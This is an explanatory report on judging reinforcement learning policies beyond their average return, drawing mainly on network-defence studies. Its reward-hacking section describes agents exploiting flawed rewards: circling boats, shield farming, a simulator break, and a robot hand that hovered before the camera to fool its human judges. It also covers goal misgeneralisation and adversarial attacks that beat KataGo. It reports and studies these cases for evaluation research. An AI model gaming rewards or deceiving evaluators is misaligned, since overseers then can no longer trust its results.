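# Checking a Reinforcement Learning Policy Before Deployment: Individual Decisions and Overall Strategy

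## Policies, rewards and the two levels of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error rather than by copying correct answers. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and over many attempts comes to favour actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have used the method to master chess and Go, control robots and defend computer networks against intruders. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes.

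Before a policy is deployed, someone has to judge whether it behaves acceptably. The usual evidence is its average score in tests. That score combines the results of thousands of decisions, so it doesn't show whether each decision was reasonable or whether the decisions together form the strategy the agent's developers intended.

### How an agent learns a policy

Network defence is a convenient example because break-ins and repairs are easy to picture. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 practitioners, describes the usual set-up. A defending agent protects a network of computers, or hosts, from a simulated attacker, sometimes with simulated ordinary users at work on the network. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, then receives a new observation and a reward.

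An observation is the information the agent receives, usually a list of numbers that covers far less than the full state of the network. In CAGE 2, a popular simulated company network with 13 hosts, each observation has 52 bits, four per host, and the agent has 145 possible actions, such as analysing a host, placing a decoy or restoring a host to a clean state (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*). Fifty-two bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion different observations, too many to list in a table, so a neural network represents the policy instead. It takes an observation as input and outputs a probability for each action, written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*.

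People write the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward. In an example from Hicks and colleagues, the reward is −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Such numbers are a proxy for the intended behaviour, which is what the people responsible for the system want it to do, whether or not the formula captures it.

An episode is one complete run of the task, from a fresh start until a fixed number of steps has passed or an outcome such as a win ends it. A trajectory is the record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards during an episode. Real networks do not restart every hundred steps, and Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed-length episodes bias agents towards short-term wins.

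Within an episode the agent has to look past the next reward, because a restore costs something now and may save much more later. Training therefore maximises the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with less weight on distant ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps after that one carries about 35% of its face value; with $\gamma = 0.99$, about 90%. If the episode ends, so does the sum. (Some authors start the numbering at $r_t$, which changes nothing of substance.)

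At the start of training, the network's choices are close to random. The agent plays for a while, and the training algorithm then calculates each action's advantage, which *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines as the return that followed the action minus the return expected from that situation. The algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable in similar situations and actions with a negative advantage become less probable. The agent then plays again, and the process repeats. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Bates and colleagues describe as one of the most widely used algorithms for network defence, works roughly this way. Other algorithms estimate the value of every available action and pick the action with the highest estimate. With either type of algorithm, the makers' intentions influence training only through the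 reward.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error. Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 agents for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps. Agents make many mistakes during training, which no network owner would allow on a live system, so developers train them in a simulator, a program that imitates the network, its users and its attackers. The imitation is never exact. A simulator artefact is a feature of the simulator that is absent from the real system and that an agent can come to rely on. Hicks and colleagues caution that agents that learn from artefacts may do very well in the simulator but behave poorly and unpredictably outside it.

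### What a standard evaluation reports, and to whom

When training ends, the developer freezes the policy, runs it through a batch of test episodes, adds up the rewards in each and takes the mean. For $N$ episodes, where episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, the average return is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_t^{(i)}$$

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) note in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that many papers train on discounted return but report the average episodic return without discounting.

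Test batches are typically large; Bates and colleagues, for example, ran each finished policy for 1,000 episodes. They write that earlier work on network defence judged agents only by the mean and variance of episodic reward. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who build simulated attackers have similarly limited information, because in practice they look at aggregate reward curves and final success rates. Hicks and colleagues consider average reward insufficient on its own because a policy can collect reward in ways its makers never wanted.

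Besides the developer, system owners, operators and subject-matter experts have a stake in the result. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the owners and operators of real systems often demand a minimum level of performance before they give a new policy access, and want to understand its failures. Subject-matter experts, such as clinicians, network defenders or plant operators, know the task but not necessarily machine learning. Developers need them early to help write the reward function, and later to judge the resulting policy.

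Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) describe part of this division of labour in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*. They tell developers to settle the reward function with security experts and to review their assumptions, such as that detection alerts arrive reliably, with domain experts. They also expect robust testing before any operational use.

One firm can build the agents and others can check them. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* describes a programme of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in which Frazer-Nash Consultancy supplies the defending agents. A separate track under QinetiQ and QTSL provides the test environments and evaluates the agents' performance.

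### Micro and macro behaviour

Micro behaviour is what a policy does at a single step, given what it observes at that step. An example is restoring a server when every reading is clean, which a person can judge from a line or two of the trajectory.

Macro behaviour is the pattern that the actions form over one or more episodes, which is ordinarily called the strategy. Rachum and colleagues, who want to explain such patterns, say that a behaviour consists of actions, recurs in separate episodes, comes in degrees, and concerns only certain situations or kinds of action. One of their examples is a fleet of robotaxis that brakes needlessly hard near cyclists. Any one hard stop might have had a good reason, but the tendency becomes visible when someone compares many stops. Because the tendency comes in degrees, an evaluator can quantify it with a behaviour measure.

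"Micro" and "macro" are not settled terms for the two levels of behaviour. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues designed a review procedure for people who know a domain but not AI. Their paper, *Why did my AI agent lose?*, refers to an episode level and a decision level, with a further level for explanations. Rachum and colleagues sort earlier research by what it tries to explain, and count 105 papers on single actions, 11 on trajectories and 192 on whole policies. They treat behaviour as a recurring pattern, which fits none of these categories because it covers more than one trajectory but less than everything a policy does.

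Goel and colleagues prefer the terms "strategic" and "tactical". They apply "policy-level" to the tactical side, whereas *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) reserves it for methods that summarise long-term behaviour, so the word "policy" can mislead readers who compare papers.

Players of strategy games use a similar pair of terms, but these match the ones in this report only loosely. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which turned StarCraft II into a test for teams of agents, defines macromanagement as high-level strategy, such as running an economy, and micromanagement ("micro") as fine control of individual units. Kiting, in which units with ranged weapons keep backing away from their pursuers while shooting at them, is a classic example of micro. It takes many steps, so under this report's definitions it is a pattern and belongs to macro behaviour.

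Traffic researchers make a different distinction, between one vehicle and many. *Aligning Microscopic Vehicle and Macroscopic Traffic Statistics* (2026) scores a driving policy microscopically, by how closely its actions match those of observed vehicles, and macroscopically, by how well the simulated traffic reproduces aggregate statistics. In this usage, even the state of a whole road at a single instant is macroscopic.

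### Two defenders with the same return

A small invented example shows how the score can fail to reflect the two levels of behaviour. A defender protects one server from one attacker over an episode of 100 steps. The defender loses 1 point for each step that ends with the server compromised, and 1 point for each restore. In each step, the defender acts first, then the attacker, and then the simulator calculates the score. The defender sees two readings, which show whether the server was compromised at the end of each of the last two steps. The simulated attacker strikes ten times, at steps 4, 14, 24 and so on up to 94.

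Agent A restores the server when both readings show a compromise. The attack lands at step 4, the server is still compromised at the end of step 5, and A restores it at step 6. A loses two points for the compromise and one for the restore, so ten attacks bring the return to −30. Restoring one step earlier each time would have given −20. A's caution has some justification, though, because Mavroudis and colleagues list false alerts among the sources of noise in a real defender's observations.

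Agent B ignores its observations and restores at every fifth step, from step 5 to step 100. The restore at step 5 happens to undo the attack of step 4 after one point of damage, but the restore at step 10 repairs nothing. Over the episode, B loses 10 points to compromise and 20 to restores, so its return is also −30.

Suppose each attack comes one step later. A also restores one step later, so nothing else changes for it. B still restores at step 5, which is now just before the attack, so the server stays compromised from step 5 to step 9, until the next restore is due.

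| Agent | Attacks at steps | Points lost to compromise | Points lost to restores | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 14, …, 94 | 20 | 10 | −30 |
| B | 4, 14, …, 94 | 10 | 20 | −30 |
| A | 5, 15, …, 95 | 20 | 10 | −30 |
| B | 5, 15, …, 95 | 50 | 20 | −70 |

The result depends on who moves first. Bates and colleagues note that in CAGE 2 the attacker normally moves before the defender. In that order, B's restore at step 5 would undo that step's attack before the simulator counted it, and the later attacks would *raise* B's return to −20.

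Training on the original schedule would not have favoured A either. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from the start of the episode is about −19.1 for A and −18.9 for B, because the last of B's three penalties in each ten-step cycle comes at the tenth step, while the last of A's comes at the sixth. The attacker's fixed rhythm is an artefact of the simulator, and B's policy works only to the extent that real attackers follow it.

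A reviewer who checks B's decisions one at a time on the original schedule will find restores with no sign of attack. Both readings are clean at ten of B's twenty restores, including the one at step 10. But at step 5 the latest reading shows a compromise and B restores at once, a step sooner than A would. A reviewer who sampled only steps like that one would conclude that B is the better defender. On the later schedule, B also fails to act when it should, doing nothing from step 6 to step 9 while a server is visibly compromised.

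The whole episode shows that B follows a fixed timetable instead of defending against attacks. It restores every five steps, whatever happened in between. But one episode is still weak evidence, because A's restores are also evenly spaced on the original schedule, at steps 6, 16 and so on to 96. A reviewer who saw only the list of restores could suspect A of following a timetable too. Episodes with different attack times distinguish the two policies. When the attacks move to steps 5, 15, …, 95, A's restores move to 7, 17, …, 97, while B's stay at the same steps as before.

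## How a high average return can mislead

The two defenders in the invented example both scored −30, yet only one of them was responding to attacks. To treat a high average return as evidence of intended behaviour is to make an inference, and the inference needs four premises that people seldom write down:

- The reward function expresses the goal.
- The test episodes resemble the situations that the policy will meet in use.
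- The average does not hide rare disasters.
- The number is stable, so that another batch of tests or another training run would give much the same result.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold.

### The case for average return

Average return is popular because it takes only simulator time to measure, lets teams that share a simulator compare their agents on a single scale, and doesn't depend on reviewers' taste, which can be wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke with convention. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, a DeepMind researcher who was at the match, recalling that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players now consider the move reasonable. A panel grading each decision by the standards of the day would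 probably have marked it as an error.

Training on a single score can also produce good behaviour that nobody specified. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a two-legged robot that receives reward for forward speed and learns to balance and walk, although neither is part of the reward formula.

In chess, the score is almost the same as the goal, since a player wants to win and the program gets a point for winning. Hicks and colleagues observe that chess fits the reinforcement learning framework without significant changes, while network defence has several objectives that may change over time and are hard to express as one number. Hospitals, power plants and roads are probably more like network defence than like chess.

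### Rewards that miss the goal

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

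This is reward hacking, in which an agent does well by the written reward and badly by the goal behind it. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Call the written reward the proxy, and call a reward that captured the goal exactly the true reward. Let $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

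$$\tilde{J}(\pi_1) < \tilde{J}(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2)$$

Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then raises the score but makes the result worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise their actions freely, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable in this way, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so does not distinguish between policies.

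The theorem shows only that the two policies can exist, and training may never produce them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, which counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some baseline, such as typical human driving.

Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", predicts that optimising a proxy harder will at first help and then hurt. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small artificial decision problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew a true reward at random, blended it with a second random reward to make proxies, and optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. Because the rewards were randomly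 generated, this figure is not an estimate of the rate for rewards that engineers write with care.

Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Expected return is the sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by reward, so a reward function defines a direction in the space of those frequencies. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction, which at first also raises the true return. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary of the achievable frequencies and has to move along it. This still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return, and a developer who tracks only the proxy return would not see the decline.

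Developers often have little choice but to use a proxy. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface, success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for success learns nothing. Developers therefore usually train agents on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring entries in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

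A reviewer can catch some of these faults before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of for an outcome |
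| Mismatched preferences | A higher return for a trajectory that people agree is worse |
| Undesired risk tolerance | A failure rate that people would reject but that still yields more return than doing nothing |
| Learnable loopholes | A bad pattern in trained policies that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters to people but is absent from the formula |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
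| Trial-and-error design | A reward that its designer tuned until the agents performed well |
| Incomplete description | A publication that omits the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an episode |

Shaping rewards (the table's first row) are extra rewards for intermediate steps. They speed up learning, but DeepMind (2020) warns that they can change which policy is optimal, and gives the CoastRunners targets as an example.

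Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found clear reward shaping in 13 of them. For nine, they could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return of a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the reward for distance covered outweighs the penalty for the collision. The comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic and needs no trained agent.

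### Tests that miss the situations that matter

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was worth 10 points, so the reward matched the goal. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

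They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in unfamiliar conditions the policy keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the average return over levels of that kind could not have distinguished the two goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify how low the reward in the new conditions has to be.

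Even an average from the right test levels can be hard to interpret. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. Recordings of the episodes were more informative than either number. In one, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

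Later work has found remedies for this particular failure. Langosco and colleagues themselves found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues raised the success rate to 71.70% with a proprietary algorithm that produces two candidate goals for a person to choose between.

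The simple remedies work only if someone already suspects that the coin's position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training may not reveal this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may produce that policy. If the two goals lead to different behaviour in most deployment levels, the policy fails in most of them.

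Their alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best return achievable in that level. They prove that near-optimal training of this kind rules out goal misgeneralisation within the levels available to the adversary. Existing algorithms only approximate this training, and in their grid-world experiments these algorithms were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels.

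The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents were trained on one target and then another. When tested on 276 pairs of objects, the agents were still attracted to features of the first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target did not share them. Someone who knew only the final reward function would therefore have mispredicted some of their choices.

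Go is a harder test of the premise, because winning is the right thing to reward and the strongest programs far surpass people. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of games.

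An adversarial policy beat the Go program KataGo by getting it to let a large ring of its stones be captured. The adversary loses to amateurs, but human experts can learn its trick and use it to beat KataGo. An evaluator who tested KataGo only against strong conventional opponents would have measured its strength correctly but missed this weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this attack, and none removed the weakness. The first, training KataGo on examples of the trap, reduced the original adversary's win rate to zero. The researchers then trained the adversary further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. The second, nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender, produced a program that beat the earlier attackers but lost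 90% of its games to a new variant. The third, a different type of neural network, was also vulnerable to ring attacks. A policy can therefore pass a test for a known failure and still fail in almost the same way.

### Rare disasters inside a good average

Suppose one agent scores −10 in 990 test episodes and −500 in the other 10, for an average return of −14.9. Another agent scores −15 in every episode. The first agent's average is higher by 0.1, despite its 10 disastrous episodes.

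Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, brings out the difference. It is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With the $N$ returns sorted from worst to best as $G_{(1)} \le G_{(2)} \le \dots \le G_{(N)}$, and $k = \alpha N$ a whole number,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)}$$

For $\alpha$ = 5% and 1,000 episodes, $k$ is 50. The erratic agent's worst 50 episodes are its 10 disasters and 40 ordinary episodes. Their returns add up to −5,400, so the measure is −108, compared with −15 for the steady agent. The measure depends heavily on $\alpha$. For the erratic agent, it is −500 at 1% and equals the mean at 100%.

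The worst-5% figure needs a lot of test episodes. If each episode has a 1% chance of disaster, about 37% of 100-episode batches will contain no disasters, and in those batches the erratic agent will appear to score a steady −10. The number of disasters will vary even in batches of 1,000, and the worst-5% figure is −59 with 5 disasters but −157 with 15.

Published driving rewards show how cheaply an average can trade disasters against routine success. For their check on risk tolerance, Knox and colleagues ask what share $p$ of trips must succeed before driving earns the same expected return as staying parked:

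$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a driving policy earns +1 for completing a 10-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing halfway. If it completes each trip with probability $p$, driving and staying parked have the same average return at $p$ = 10/11. That is ten completed trips for each crash, or one crash every 105 kilometres. Any policy that drives and crashes less often than that has a higher average return than one that stays parked.

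Even under the strictest of the nine driving rewards, a policy could be acceptable while crashing 2,000 times as often as the paper roughly estimates a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. Knox and colleagues exempt one of the nine from real-world standards because it came from a racing video game. They also consider a defence of low penalties, that an agent penalised too heavily for crashing may learn never to move. They answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

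Conditional value at risk does not correct for a penalty that is too small, because it is calculated from the same returns. If the penalty for a crash is small, even the worst 5% of episodes will seem tolerable. A tester who cares about crashes should count them separately.

### How stable the number is

Training depends heavily on chance. The network starts with random weights, the agent tries random actions, and the simulator generates random events. Developers control this with a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. The same code can produce a different policy with a new seed, because the agent learns from data it gathers itself and early luck affects what it sees later. If five runs of one training program produced policies with average returns of −12, −13, −14, −15 and −46, a developer could truthfully report that the method scores −12, the best result, or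 that it scores −20 on average.

Although a deployment decision concerns one frozen policy, the other four runs matter if the developer later retrains the agent, say after a change to the network it defends, because the next run may be the one that scores −46. They also matter if the developer chose the policy because it had the best score. Suppose ten seeds yield ten policies identical to the erratic agent above, and each gets its own 1,000 test episodes. By luck, the best of the ten will typically show five or six disasters instead of ten, and its average will be about −12.7, although its true average is −14.9. Testing the chosen policy on a fresh batch of episodes removes this bias.

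Three defenders in the Go experiments got lucky test results, each of which depended on how one training run of the opponent turned out. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, the defenders from rounds five, six and eight held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders had been no more robust than the last defender, and that their attackers had got stuck during training.

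Apparent improvements can also disappear in a new setting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices, many of them from earlier papers, for systems that write and revise reward functions automatically. Across nine tasks, only four clearly helped. Hicks and colleagues list statistical significance among the core challenges for network defence.

### Would a better reward function be enough?

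A better reward function could have prevented the failure in CoastRunners, but it would not have helped in CoinRun or Go, where the reward was already right. Sometimes the reward is easy to fix. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the game *Pokémon Red* that received reward for seeing new images and stayed where it could see animated flowers and water. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent started exploring.

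Other fixes to the reward only expose another flaw. Agents in the StarCraft benchmark received reward for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate and damaged them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. In another project, human judges replaced the reward formula and watched on a screen to see whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

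Part of the problem is how people write rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts typically judge how good each action is in each situation, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. Suppose a designer gives +1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away, which seems sensible at every step. An agent five steps from the goal earns 5 by walking there and ending the episode, but 50 by shuffling forwards and backwards for 100 steps. Booth and colleagues also found that designers who tune a reward by trial and error can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings. Such tuning is common, and all eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done it.

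Language models now write reward functions too, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that these typically far surpass human-written ones. The faults have become less frequent but still occur. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined the reward functions that two automatic methods produced for 20 robot-hand tasks and found that 10.4% from one method and 4.7% from the other let agents collect high reward while failing the task.

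Benchmark scores may not reveal such failures, because the benchmarks' rewards have loopholes. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid robot earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place, so the fault was in the reward rather than the training. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Only two people rated the recordings, and both also wrote the paper, but that much force is clearly excessive regardless of their ratings.

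*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable mainly for the situations the designer had in mind, and has the agent act cautiously elsewhere. More recent methods use additional evidence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) guarantees that the best policy under its repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy, but this guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. Someone has to look at what the agent does to state those preferences, and the paper cautions that the result may mislead if they do not reflect what the person really believes.

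## Evidence from network-defence agents

Several network-defence studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded the average return along with what the agents did and what happened to the network, so readers can compare the agents' returns with their behaviour. All the studies took place in simulators.

### Compromises that begin and end within one step

A typical simulator calculates the reward and the next observation only after the attacker and the defender have both moved. If the attacker takes over a server and the defender, moving second, restores it, the server is clean when the step ends and the network looks as if no attack had happened. Bates and colleagues point out that the defender cannot reliably tell this from a step with no attack, because it also observes the network only at the end of the step. On a real network, the intruder would have had some time on the server, perhaps enough to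 copy a password.

To count these compromises, they read the simulator's internal state during the step as well as at the end, and keep the larger number:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ are the numbers of compromised hosts partway through step $t$ and at its end. If three hosts are compromised during the step and the defender cleans one of them, this ground-truth score is 3, while a standard evaluation would give 2. A lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on any reward function, so it can also be used to compare agents trained on different rewards, whose returns are on different scales.

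### Five reward functions on one scale

Bates and colleagues used the simulators MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed, and Yawning Titan, which is more abstract. They set up Yawning Titan as a line of 2 to 50 hosts. The attacker enters at a fixed point, attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. The defender can scan the network or restore a host, and in most of the results below it can also place a decoy.

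They compared sparse rewards, which depend on only one or two outcomes, with dense rewards, which assign values to many states or actions. For each combination of reward, network and order of moves, they trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The last two columns of the table give the average ground-truth score, in hosts per step. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and orders of moves.

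| Reward | Rule in Yawning Titan, per step | Rule in MiniCAGE, per step | Yawning Titan score | MiniCAGE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every host is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.35 |
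| Dense negative | −1 per compromised host | Not tested | 6.29 | – |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised host, plus charges for actions | The standard CAGE 2 reward | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In the 50-host network with the attacker moving first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the attacker strikes in 90% of steps and the defender can only clean up afterwards. All 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward and all 25 trained on the positive-negative reward reached this score, but none of the 50 agents trained on the two dense rewards did.

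A developer who compared only the returns would have preferred the setting with more compromised hosts. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward earned 100 points out of 100, although the attacker held a host at some point in about 90% of the steps. When the defender moved first, their return fell to 93.5, and the number of compromised hosts fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per step.

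The sparse negative reward did even worse. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with it had an average return of 0.0, the maximum, even though 9.3 hosts were compromised in networks averaging 17.4. An agent can avoid this reward's penalty entirely by keeping a single host clean.

### What the agents did

The order of moves also changed the agents' strategy. The next table gives average action counts for a 100-step episode in Yawning Titan. In the random order, the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond.

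| Order of moves | Training reward | Restores | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | Sparse positive | 100 | 0 |
| Attacker first | Complex dense negative | 81 | 19 |
| Defender first | Sparse positive | 1 | 99 |
| Defender first | Complex dense negative | 41 | 58 |
| Random | Sparse positive | 59 | 41 |
| Random | Complex dense negative | 81 | 18 |

A defender can undo each attack if it always moves second, or lay a trap for it if it always moves first. Both strategies are close to perfect in their own turn order, but real attackers do not take turns. When the turn order was random, every reward produced worse agents, with average scores ranging from 4.50 for the positive-negative reward to 13.24 for the complex dense one.

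Restoring a host at every step would also be unacceptable on most real networks, since a restore takes the host out of service. The ground-truth score does not include this downtime, so by that measure the policy is optimal. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly without any penalty for them. Their MiniCAGE agents did so, but in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on the sparse positive and sparse positive-negative rewards restored a host at every step, more often than agents trained on either dense reward.

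In MiniCAGE, the attacker must pass through user hosts and then enterprise hosts to reach the operational server. Bates and colleagues measured how far the attacker got in an average episode.

| Event, per 100-step episode | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Attacker gains privileged access to that server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
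| Attacker gains privileged access to an enterprise host | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Attacker gains privileged access to a user host | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Defender restores a host | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

The sparse positive agents kept the attacker among the user hosts, which matter least. The agents trained on the standard reward let it reach the enterprise hosts and even the server, but almost always stopped it from disrupting the server. The sparse positive agents had fewer compromised hosts but allowed about nine times as many disruptions, so which agent is better depends on which of these the owner most wants to avoid.

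Their bad cases were also worse. In the worst 5% of cases, the ground-truth score was 3.11 for the sparse positive agents and 2.02 for the standard ones. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix this. They also consider that the surest way to protect the server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck nearby, which they regard as untenable in a real network.

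### Why the simple rewards did better, and where they did not

The standard CAGE 2 reward deducts one point for each restore, one point for each step an enterprise host is compromised, and only 0.1 points for each step a user host is compromised. These penalties give an agent little immediate incentive to restore a user host, even though every attack starts on one. Agents trained on this reward made 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise hosts, while the sparse positive agents made 63 of their 66 on user hosts. Bates and colleagues think the penalties explain the difference. The counts fit that explanation, but no experiment changed the penalties one at a time.

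The researchers tested whether the sparse reward's advantage came from its positive numbers. Subtracting 1 from this reward at every step does not change which policy is best, and in a 10-host network, agents trained on the shifted reward did about as well. Agents trained on a dense positive reward did about as badly as those trained on the dense negative one, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity rather than sign. A wider range of shifts affected performance until the researchers changed a detail of their PPO software that had let large errors in estimating returns hold back policy updates.

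Sparse rewards can fail when the rewarded outcome is too rare to learn from, as in NetHack. Network defence largely avoids this problem when the agent is rewarded for a clean network, because each episode starts with the network clean or nearly clean. The agent collects the reward at once and has to learn how to keep it. A sparse negative reward lacks this advantage because the penalty becomes rarer as the defence improves, leaving less to learn from. The advantage also doesn't extend to tasks such as a robot reaching a distant goal, where the agent starts without the reward. Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

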